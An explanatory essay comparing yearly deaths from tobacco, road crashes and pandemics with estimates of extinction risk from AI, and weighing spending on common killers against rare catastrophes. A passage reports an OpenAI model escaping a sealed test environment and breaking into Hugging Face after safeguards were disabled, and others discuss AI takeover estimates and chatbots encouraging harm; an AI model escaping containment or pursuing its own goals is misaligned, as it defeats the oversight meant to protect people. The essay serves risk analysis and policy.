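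| Tobacco, 2023 | 7.36 million | Global Burden of Disease study |
| Respiratory pandemics | 2.5 million expected | Madhav and colleagues |
| Epidemics, at the 1900–2023 rate | 2.28 million expected | *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* |
| Epidemics, at the 1485–2000 rate | 1.5 million expected | adjusted tolls from Cirillo and Taleb |
| Epidemics, rough check | 0.7–3.5 million expected | Cirillo and Taleb; Corral |
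| Road crashes, 2023 and 2025 | 1.16–1.34 million | WHO; Global Burden of Disease study |
| Influenza pandemics | 0.72 million expected | Fan and colleagues |
| Respiratory pandemics, nine simulated years in ten | fewer than about 1,400 | Madhav and colleagues |

In the simulations, the average annual death toll from pandemics is more than a thousand times the toll in most years. Pandemics may well kill more people than road crashes in the long run, but the evidence doesn't settle this, because some estimates of the average are higher than the road toll and others are lower. Someone who compared road deaths with pandemic deaths in a typical year would wrongly conclude that pandemics hardly matter.

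The comparison with tobacco is clearer, because none of the expected figures in the table reaches half of tobacco's toll. The higher averages come from including the sixteenth century, or from combining the most pessimistic curve with the highest count of epidemics. Neither approach describes natural pandemics today well.

### What the estimates leave out

Madhav and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because they leave out bacterial diseases, diseases that insects carry, and viruses not yet known to science. HIV, which has killed tens of millions of people, was once such a virus. The simulations also stop when a new disease becomes permanent, so they miss later deaths from it. But the true average could still be below 2.5 million if the model overestimates how likely the largest pandemics are.

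The simulations also exclude laboratory accidents. REPPARE points out that COVID-19 may have started with one and argues that, if so, it doesn't belong in a model of natural outbreaks. Removing it would lower the estimate for natural pandemics, but a laboratory origin would also be strong evidence that accidents are a serious danger, so it would not be a reason to expect fewer deaths overall.

The most important omission is a pathogen that somebody designs or deliberately releases. A natural virus has to spread from wherever it first infects people, but an attacker could choose a pathogen that is both contagious and deadly and release it in many cities at once. Historical death tolls are almost no help in estimating how likely this is, especially if new technology, including AI, makes such attacks easier.

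The available probabilities are based on people's judgement. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* cites a tournament in which people with good forecasting records and experts on the subject estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimates were equivalent to about 1 in 800,000 a year for the forecasters and 1 in 8,000 for the experts. With a world population of 8 billion, that means roughly 10,000 expected deaths a year by the forecasters' estimate and 1 million by the experts'. These figures exclude attacks that would kill many people but not everyone.

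Together, the experts' 1 million deaths a year and the 2.5 million from natural pandemics are still less than half of tobacco's total. Closing the gap would require about a 1 in 260 chance each year of a smaller attack that killed a billion people.

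## What can past deaths say about the risk from AI?

People who estimate pandemic deaths can choose from centuries of records, but the record for AI covers only about ten years. It contains few known deaths and no accident or attack in which AI killed thousands of people at once. By deaths per year so far, AI ranks far below tobacco, road crashes and falls. Yet some of the researchers who build the most advanced systems think AI could kill everyone within a decade.

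### The deaths on record

There is no agreed total of deaths caused by AI. Milwaukee Independent mentions "dozens of cases" in which AI systems contributed to deaths or made them more likely, in settings from military drones to medical diagnosis. The public databases count incidents, not deaths. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three of these databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 in which AI had directly or indirectly caused harm. Many did not resemble fatal accidents. For example, a Google chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent.

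Even the number of incidents is rough. The OECD monitor lists about 18,857 entries, but these include hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. Atherton (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, some of them from older news reports, so entries can increase even when harm does not. But companies had themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with company filings. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some false entries probably gives a lower limit.

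Attributing a death to AI is harder than counting incidents. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Nobody can observe whether he would have died without it. Researchers can estimate tobacco's share of deaths across a population, but chatbots are too new for a comparable estimate. War is probably the largest source of uncertainty in the count. When software helps an officer choose a target and a person fires the missile, a count of AI deaths could include everyone killed or nobody. Including all such deaths might bring the total to thousands.

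A better count of deaths caused by AI would hardly change its rank among causes of death. Tobacco kills about 14 people a minute, so 1,000 AI deaths a year would equal about 71 minutes of tobacco deaths. If AI killed 100,000 people a year, it would still kill an eighth as many as falls do.

The severity of the incidents might show whether the risk is heavy-tailed. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) measures how concentrated the harm was in 1,498 incidents from a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It uses versions of the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, and finds that physical harm was among the most concentrated of ten kinds of harm. This is only weak evidence of a heavy tail, because physical harm would also look concentrated if most incidents hurt nobody physically. The ratings also can't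 be used to calculate a tail exponent, because they are ordered grades.

Incidents involving self-driving vehicles vary less in severity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) classes 96 per cent of them as negligible or minor and only three as substantial. Severity seemed to rise over time, but the trend could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

Ten years without an AI catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is low. They are compatible with a yearly chance of up to about 26 per cent, by the calculation behind the rule of three. That calculation assumes the risk stayed the same throughout, but the systems that now cause most concern didn't exist for most of that time.

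### Arguments from present harms

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, agreed with him and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. Over the following weeks many commentators replied that such fears were misplaced.

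Few of them argued as Shaver had about furniture. The journalist Amanda Shendruk came closest in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), where she contrasted extinction with plane crashes, whose odds come from over a century of safety data. AI has never caused an extinction, so she considers Hubinger's figure a hunch that distracts from harms already happening. Her examples include a self-driving car that struck a child and criminals who used faked videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

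Shendruk is right that no count of past events supports 10 per cent, but no count supports a much lower figure either, and the harms she lists aren't evidence for or against extinction. She adds that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, makes a similar point about an English archbishop who announced in 1014 that the world was nearing its end. Failed prophecies are a good reason to distrust people who offer no evidence, but they are weaker evidence about a specific technology. Past predictions of extinction also had to be wrong for us to have a record of them, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

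Others argued mainly about which risks deserve attention. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, wanted urgent laws against fraud and deepfakes and said that Hubinger's number seemed to have no basis. Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, pointed to job losses and the environmental damage from data centres. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) also told readers to look at the damage AI is doing now.

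Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In experiments with more than 10,000 people, those who read about extinction became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments measured what individuals worry about, so legislators with limited time could still neglect one problem for the other.

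The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a different and stronger argument in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepted that AI is already harmful and poses many real risks, but wrote that he had never seen anyone explain convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would kill every last person. He also thinks that talk of doom has made the leading companies richer by attracting investors. The warnings could have that effect and still be true. The lack of a convincing explanation is a reason to think extinction less likely, but it matters less for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

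In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) expects that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. That is reassuring only if intelligence brings concern for others, and many intelligent people have been cruel. Franzen worries more about people using AI to hurt one another. The incidents that Giudici and colleagues studied fit this concern, since malicious actors were involved in 567 of the 1,498, the largest group.

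Two other writers don't defend the death count, though they are easy to mistake for people who do. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) addressed regulation, arguing that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, wrote that the real counter-argument is about framing, not numbers or probabilities. He objected that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and that interviewers defer to its employees.

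### AI as the likeliest cause of death

According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident." Christiano helped to invent a standard method of training AI systems with human feedback and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the most likely cause of death can still be improbable. In Canada, cancer, the leading cause of death, accounts for about a quarter of deaths. If p is the chance that AI kills someone, their chance of dying of cancer falls to about a quarter of 1 − p. The two chances are equal when p is 20 per cent. Christiano's statement therefore requires p to be only a little over 20 per cent, whereas the subheading of Wells's article says that AI will probably kill most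 of us.

Christiano also estimated the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them. If development continues as fast as possible, he put the chance within three years at "something like a coin flip". He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, but he did not equate takeover with extinction. If the chance of takeover is 50 per cent, a person's risk of death reaches 20 per cent when a takeover would have a 40 per cent chance of killing them. If governments slow development and the chance of takeover falls to 30 per cent, a takeover would need a 67 per cent chance of killing them to produce the same 20 per cent risk. Both thresholds would be lower if the risk continued after three years.

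In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) used expected deaths to explain why he had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. He wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

The calculation takes 0.1 per cent to mean a tenth of a percentage point, for instance from 10 per cent to 9.9. If it instead means a thousandth of the existing risk, a 10 per cent risk would fall to 9.99 per cent, saving 820,000 expected lives. Nobody could measure either change. Gowers's claim is also conditional, and he says he is far too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk.

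### The break-even probability

Tobacco kills 7.36 million people a year. With 8.2 billion people alive, a yearly extinction risk of about 0.09 per cent (7.36 million ÷ 8.2 billion) would mean the same number of expected deaths per year.

| Cause | Deaths per year | Equal chance of extinction per year | Per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 7.36 million | 1 in 1,100 | 0.9% |
| Respiratory pandemics (Madhav and colleagues) | 2.5 million expected | 1 in 3,300 | 0.3% |
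| Road crashes (WHO) | 1.16 million | 1 in 7,100 | 0.14% |
| Falls | 0.80 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |

A 1 per cent chance of AI causing extinction in the next ten years would mean slightly more expected deaths per year than tobacco causes. Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent a decade comes to about 82 million expected deaths a year, eleven times tobacco's toll. Shendruk describes Hubinger's estimate as covering the years to 2030 rather than a decade, which would more than double the yearly risk.

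Many published estimates of the risk from AI give no time period. Shendruk lists 10 to 25 per cent for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and over 95 per cent for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Even spread over a century, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies would mean 8.2 million expected deaths a year.

Smaller disasters would have to be much more frequent to match tobacco's deaths per year on average. One that killed a billion people would need a chance of about 1 in 140 a year, and one that killed 100 million about 1 in 14. Disasters that killed 10 million each would have to happen about three times every four years. Unless enormous disasters are likely, most of the case for ranking AI above tobacco depends on extinction or something close to it.

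### What forecasters have estimated

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the largest organised attempt to estimate this probability. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the estimates for engineered pathogens, had 169 participants. Some were experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made estimates alone, then worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their estimates.

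Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the groups' estimates. Superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts gave 3 per cent. The general experts on existential risk gave the highest median, 4.75 per cent, as Shendruk reports.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, though each question about extinction went to only some of them. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years was 5 per cent, and the mean was about 14 per cent.

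The next table spreads each probability evenly over its period and assumes that the population stays at 8.2 billion.

| Estimate | Chance of extinction from AI | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | above 10% within a decade | above 82 million |
| AI researchers, mean | 14% within 100 years | 12 million |
| *Tobacco* | | *7.36 million* |
| Existential-risk experts, median | 4.75% by 2100 | 5.0 million |
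| AI researchers, median | 5% within 100 years | 4.1 million |
| AI experts in the tournament, median | 3% by 2100 | 3.2 million |
| *Road crashes* | | *1.16–1.34 million* |
| *Falls* | | *0.80 million* |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.4 million |

All three medians from experts and researchers are between the death tolls from road crashes and tobacco. The superforecasters' median is half the toll from falls. The AI researchers' figures overestimate deaths because the question also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered.

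The mean answer from the same survey implies more expected deaths per year than tobacco causes, while the median implies fewer. Expected deaths are a kind of mean, so someone who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean. But a few people who answered 90 per cent can raise it a great deal, and there is no obvious reason to trust them as much as the rest.

Spreading the risk evenly also hides when it is greatest. If the whole 4.75 per cent fell within the first 20 years, expected deaths would be about 19 million a year over those years, well above the number from tobacco.

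In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and people who feared AI more were about as accurate as people who feared it less. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

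AI has progressed faster than expected, which is a reason to revise the 2022 estimates, probably upwards, since powerful systems have arrived with less time to make them safe. We can't tell from this how large the revision should be, because a forecaster who misjudged AI's progress in mathematics could still be right that AI is unlikely to kill everyone.

The public's estimates changed faster than the experts' evidence did. Franzen cites a September 2026 poll of about 2,300 people in which 64 per cent thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. Critics have accused the polling firm of asking leading questions, and most of the respondents had probably learned about the danger from the same news as everyone else.

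### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case against using such figures. They consider three bases for a probability. Insurers use past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Physicists can calculate some risks from a tested theory, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they write, in a passage that Shendruk quotes, that forecasters have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

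A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate the risk of rare disasters. Suppose two forecasters each consider 100 unrelated disasters for the coming year. The first gives each disaster a 1 per cent chance, and the second gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance. If none happens, the first forecaster's estimates implied a 37 per cent chance of that result, and the second's implied 99 per cent. The evidence favours the second forecaster by less than 3 to 1, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Forecasters can therefore exaggerate small risks for years and lose little credibility.

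AI experts have no proven advantage either. Shendruk quotes Grace and colleagues, who admit there are signs that the researchers they surveyed "are not accurate forecasters" across the range of questions.

Scott Alexander had defended such numbers earlier that year in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argued that a probability can be useful without a base rate, because it is a clearer way than words such as "possible" to tell others how likely you think an event is. He also pointed out that good forecasters have done well on many one-off events. That is a fair answer to the claim that the numbers are meaningless, but it doesn't establish that skill at forecasting elections and wars, where feedback comes within months, carries over to human extinction.

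The better reply is that low estimates are just as unreliable as high ones. Someone who ignores extinction because nobody can calculate its probability is acting as if the chance were far below 0.09 per cent a year. They have no better evidence for that than Hubinger has for 10 per cent a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't claim that the risk is zero, recommend policies that would help under a wide range of estimates, including a negligible one.

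Their objection rules out fine distinctions, such as whether the tournament experts' forecasts imply more expected deaths from AI or from tobacco. The gap between 5.0 million and 7.36 million is tiny compared with the disagreement among forecasters.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is a group of past events similar enough to a new one to suggest how likely it is. Forecasters who say AI has no base rate usually mean that people can't agree on which class to use, and the choice can greatly change the estimated risk.

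New technologies are the most reassuring reference class because none has ended humanity, but how reassuring they are depends on how many are counted. Laplace's rule gives the next technology a 1 in 22 chance of ending humanity if the list has 20 entries, and about 1 in 1,000 if it has 1,000. Most of the extra entries would be inventions such as the zip, which nobody expected to be dangerous, so the longer list is not really better evidence.

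If AI disasters resembled industrial accidents, each would kill many people and then end. The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed thousands. In 1975, the Banqiao dam and others in China failed, killing about 170,000 people by one of the higher estimates. If AI caused a disaster as deadly as Banqiao every ten years, it would kill an average of 17,000 people a year, about a fifth of 1 per cent of the number tobacco kills. Industrial accidents are a good comparison for an AI system that controls one factory or power grid. They are a weaker one for faulty software that people can copy to millions of machines, because gas disperses and floods drain away, but the copies could keep causing harm.

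Estimates based on species extinctions vary. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years. At that rate, humans would have a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, or 8,200 expected deaths a year. Since 1500, other mammals have lived alongside a far more capable species, humans, and fewer than 2 per cent of mammal species have died out. At that rate, expected deaths would be at most about 330,000 a year. Other human species did much worse. Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small humans of the Indonesian island of Flores all disappeared after modern humans spread, though climate and interbreeding may explain part of that.

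Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, favours this kind of comparison. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, quotes his advice that anyone who wonders what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should "go ask a chicken." Chickens have no control over their lives, but they outnumber every other kind of bird, so the analogy supports Christiano's fear of losing control better than it supports a fear of extinction. Unlike animals, which didn't design people, people choose how to build and train AI, and those choices could make the outcome better or worse.

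Benthall proposes using the history of people dominating other people, including with better technology, as a guide to the risk from AI. In the European conquest of the Americas, for example, the people who survived the epidemics lost most of their land and power but did not die out. Such cases suggest that an AI takeover could kill very many people without killing everyone.

He also divides risk into a hazard, the people or things exposed to it, and their vulnerability. If AI kills people by helping someone design a virus, the immediate hazard is the virus, which specialists in epidemics understand better than AI researchers do. This is the most useful of the suggestions because it replaces an event with no history with several that have some history, but it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

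### Evidence in place of a death record

Scientists have sometimes judged an unprecedented danger without any past deaths to count. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, Enrico Fermi offered colleagues a bet on whether the blast would set fire to the atmosphere. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts that Hans Bethe had already calculated that this was almost certainly impossible. He could do this because physicists understood how nuclei react and how heat escapes, but nobody can yet calculate from an advanced AI system's design what it will do.

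Engineers at nuclear plants use near misses instead. After the Lewis group reviewed the Reactor Safety Study, American regulators began to collect precursors, which are events that could have damaged a reactor core if more had gone wrong. They estimate the chance that each one would have led to core damage. Multiplying the number of precursors by their average chance gives a risk estimate long before anyone has died.

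The best-known candidate for an AI precursor happened in 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped a test environment that its engineers had meant to seal and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) lists the incident among the subjects of Christiano's lecture. Christiano said recent events were roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something really bad.

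The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, disagrees. OpenAI's engineers had switched off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have stopped the model at any time if they had been paying attention. She concludes that the company had poor security and that the AI was never out of control.

Her account of the causes is convincing, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Operators helped cause the meltdown at Three Mile Island by misreading their instruments, but their error doesn't show that reactors are safe. If engineers at a leading company left a capable model unwatched, others probably will too. However, the safeguards were switched off, which limits what we can learn from the incident about models in ordinary use.

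The calculation that works for reactors fails here at its second step, because people can count such escapes but have no tested way to estimate the chance that one ends in extinction. Suppose ten happen each year. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in extinction, the yearly risk would be 0.1 per cent, slightly more than the break-even figure for tobacco. If the chance were 1 in a million, expected deaths would be 82,000 a year, about a tenth of the toll from falls.

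Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied that second step, Hiltzik reports, by examining how AI might cause extinction with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule it out, but found that anyone attempting it would face major constraints. Vermeer calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. The study is good evidence that killing everyone would be difficult with known methods, but a system much more capable than people might overcome constraints that would stop a human attacker.

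Trends in what AI can do are easier to measure, and sometimes they affect a hazard that has killed people before, such as epidemics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about epidemics that people cause by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but a test showed that an OpenAI model had done it by April 2025.

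A rise of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, or 120,000 if such epidemics killed 10 million people on average. The experts also thought that stricter checks on synthetic DNA orders, together with safeguards in AI models, would bring the chance back down to about 0.4 per cent.

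## How should money be divided between common killers and rare catastrophes?

The biologists' forecast about stricter DNA checks is more useful to a finance minister than an estimate of total deaths, because it concerns how much danger a particular measure would remove, which can't be worked out from the size of the problem. WHO (2022) estimated the cost of 58 measures against chronic disease in low- and middle-income countries. Regular penicillin for people with rheumatic heart disease costs less than $100 per healthy year of life gained, in international dollars, which adjust for local prices. Reopening blocked arteries after a heart attack, along with the accompanying drugs, costs more than $50,000. Both treatments prevent deaths from heart disease, so the total number of those deaths can't show which treatment deserves more money.

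What counts is marginal cost-effectiveness, the harm that the next dollar prevents.

### Two equal budgets

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion a year on either a catastrophe with a 1 per cent yearly chance of killing a million people, which amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year, or a common killer that takes 100,000 lives a year. The money would either cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 1 to 0.9 per cent, saving an expected 1,000 lives a year, or cut the common killer's toll by 0.5 per cent, saving 500. Reducing the risk of the catastrophe is the better use of the money, even though the catastrophe causes only a tenth as many expected deaths.

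The result depends on the catastrophe's probability, which is the number people know least about.

| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Expected deaths per year | Saved by $1 billion spent on the catastrophe | Saved by $1 billion spent on the common killer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |

If the true chance of the catastrophe is ten times lower than officials believe, spending on it saves 100 lives, when the same money spent on a common killer would have saved 500. An official who thinks 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely should expect to save 550 lives by spending on the catastrophe. That is slightly better on average than spending on the common killer, but there is an even chance that it saves only a fifth as many lives.

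The better option should not get the whole budget either. Suppose each further $1 billion removes a tenth of the remaining chance of catastrophe. If that chance starts at 1 per cent, the first billion saves 1,000 lives, the second 900, the seventh 531 and the eighth 478. A government with $8 billion should spend $7 billion on preventing the catastrophe and $1 billion on the common killer, where the last billion saves more lives.

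### What tobacco control costs

Taxes are probably the cheapest way to reduce any of the leading causes of death. According to Resolve to Save Lives' *Tobacco Taxes Factsheet* (2026), a tax that raises prices by 10 per cent cuts consumption by 4 to 8 per cent. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, WHO expects higher tobacco taxes to add 2,400 healthy years of life per million people each year for about $10,000, or roughly $4 per healthy year. Drugs that help smokers quit would add 3,062 healthy years but cost about $170 per healthy year. These costs per healthy year are somewhat too low, because WHO looked a century ahead and discounted later costs but not later health gains.

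In *Best Investments in Chronic, Noncommunicable Disease Prevention and Control*, Watkins, Ahmed and Pickersgill calculated that raising India's cigarette tax from 57 to 75 per cent of the price would take a pack from $2.54 to $4.31, cut smoking by a third and save 910,000 lives by 2030. Running the tax would cost $5.7 million a year, or about $50 per life saved.

Economists disagree about whether to count the enjoyment that smokers lose, since most smokers regret having started. Watkins and colleagues subtract 90 per cent of the health benefits to allow for it, and still find that tobacco taxes in lower-middle-income countries return about 100 times their cost, compared with 1,300 times without the subtraction. The Indian example seems to allow much less for lost enjoyment, $320 million against $35 billion of benefits. But subtracting the full 90 per cent would still leave benefits roughly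 75 times the cost of running the tax.

The estimate of lives saved comes from a model, but the effect of tax rises on sales has been measured. In the Philippines, sales of cigarette packs fell by 32.5 per cent in the two years after a 2012 tax law, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Taxation Essential Facts* (2026).

The main obstacle is political. PAHO's *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people* reports that since 2022 only three countries have raised tobacco taxes to the recommended level, and that 134 have failed to make cigarettes less affordable. A health ministry with an extra million dollars can spend it on a campaign to persuade legislators to raise the tax, but the campaign may fail, and the figure of $50 per life doesn't include its cost.

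Other measures against chronic disease are easier to buy, but each death prevented costs more once the cheapest measures are in place. Watkins and colleagues estimate that the best-value measures, including the taxes, would prevent 12 million deaths in poorer countries by 2030 for $19 billion, or about $1,600 each. All 30 measures they studied would prevent 27 million deaths for $260 billion. Preventing the additional 15 million deaths would therefore cost about $16,000 each.

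### Building vaccine factories before a pandemic

Fan and colleagues argued for more spending on pandemic preparation but didn't estimate how much of the expected loss a given sum would prevent. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, made that estimate for one programme. Governments would spend $60 billion on vaccine factories and supplies before the next pandemic, then $5 billion a year to maintain them. The world could then vaccinate 70 per cent of its people within six months, about seven months sooner than if governments started building only after a pandemic began.

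Compared with waiting, the programme would produce $539 billion more in benefits and cost $35 billion more, with future sums discounted at 4 per cent a year. The extra cost is below $60 billion because governments would need to build less in a hurry later and could rent out the factories between pandemics.

Larger programmes bring larger total gains but less for each additional dollar:

| Spent at the start | Net gain over waiting | Net gain per additional dollar spent at the start |
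|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $303 billion | $10 |
| $60 billion | $504 billion | $7 |
| $113 billion | $705 billion | $4 |

These estimates use a fairly cautious forecast. Glennerster and colleagues expect a pandemic as severe as COVID-19 only about once in 105 years, less than half as often as Madhav's team does. They also cap pandemic intensity at a high estimate for 1918. The programme would still pay for itself unless pandemics were about 20 times rarer than they assume. It would do so even if the lives saved were given no value, because it would also prevent losses of output and schooling.

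The weaker assumption is that governments would keep paying through decades without a pandemic. Glennerster and colleagues assume that unmaintained factories lose 8 per cent of their capacity a year, so half would be gone in a little over eight years. Countries would also be tempted to let others pay, though by their estimate the United States would gain $61 billion even if it acted alone.

### Catastrophes under ordinary cost-benefit rules

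In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's usual method for judging safety rules to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They propose a package that includes protective equipment, vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume it would cut the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

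The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in the catastrophe. The cut therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still more than the cost. These figures exclude any benefit to foreigners or future generations. On the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

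The weakest step is the assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe over the coming decade by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many possible versions of that decade, and say that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That restates the assumption without giving evidence for it. With the cautious values for everything else, the package would fail the test if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points.

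Treating the measures as one package also hides large differences between them. About 94 per cent of the itemised costs are for measures against biological threats and 3 per cent for AI, although Shulman and Thornley use risk estimates in which AI is more than three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. A good return on the whole package wouldn't show that each part should get the share it does.

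Shulman and Thornley also make a more modest argument for the biological measures, which would cost about $30 billion a year. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. This argument avoids guessing about unprecedented events, but the benefit only slightly exceeds the cost, and if pandemics like COVID-19 come once a century, the measures would have to prevent a fifth of them.

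### How much to spend on AI risk

The largest sums come from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. He values an American life at $10 million, roughly as US agencies do, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. His main case assumes a 1 per cent chance that AI causes extinction in about ten years. It also assumes that half of this risk can be removed, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

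In the model, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. When Jones varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was zero in a third of them. He still defended these results in an interview with Gilson (2026), saying the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

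The main result is inconsistent with Jones's valuation of life. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 per cent of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000. Even removing the entire 1 per cent would be worth only $100,000. The error seems to come from mismatched units. Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption, but the model compares this with spending measured in ten-year periods, which makes lives count for about ten times too much.

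With consistent units, the first dollar spent in the main case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The first dollar breaks even if the risk is about 2.5 per cent and returns about $4 if the risk is 10 per cent, Hubinger's figure for the next decade.

AI safety may still be a good investment. Nobody knows whether removing half of the removable risk would take a year's GDP, and the first few billion dollars might achieve much more than later billions. At $10 million per life, a $10 billion programme would be worth its cost to Americans if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 330,000. The case for spending more than is spent now is therefore much stronger than the case for spending 8 per cent of GDP.

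### Costs per life and current spending

Dividing each programme's cost by the lives it is expected to save gives a rough comparison.

| Measure | Cost | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco tax in India (Watkins and colleagues) | $46 million | 910,000 | $50 |
| Best-value measures against chronic disease (Watkins and colleagues) | $19 billion | 12 million | $1,600 |
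| Their remaining measures | $241 billion | 15 million | $16,000 |
| Catastrophe package, cut of 0.1 points (Shulman and Thornley) | $400 billion | 5 million | $80,000 |
| Early vaccine factories (Glennerster and colleagues) | $35 billion | about 300,000 | about $115,000 |

The calculation in the last row leaves out economic gains and assumes that preventing deaths accounts for 73 per cent of the benefits, the same share as deaths make up of expected pandemic losses. If the cut were 0.5 points, the catastrophe package would cost $16,000 per life saved.

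Someone who wanted to save as many lives as possible worldwide should start with tobacco taxes and the other cheap health measures, but most governments put their own citizens first. At the 0.1-point cut, the catastrophe package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved. That is high compared with the cost per life saved by Indian tobacco taxes, but well below what American agencies will pay to save a life.

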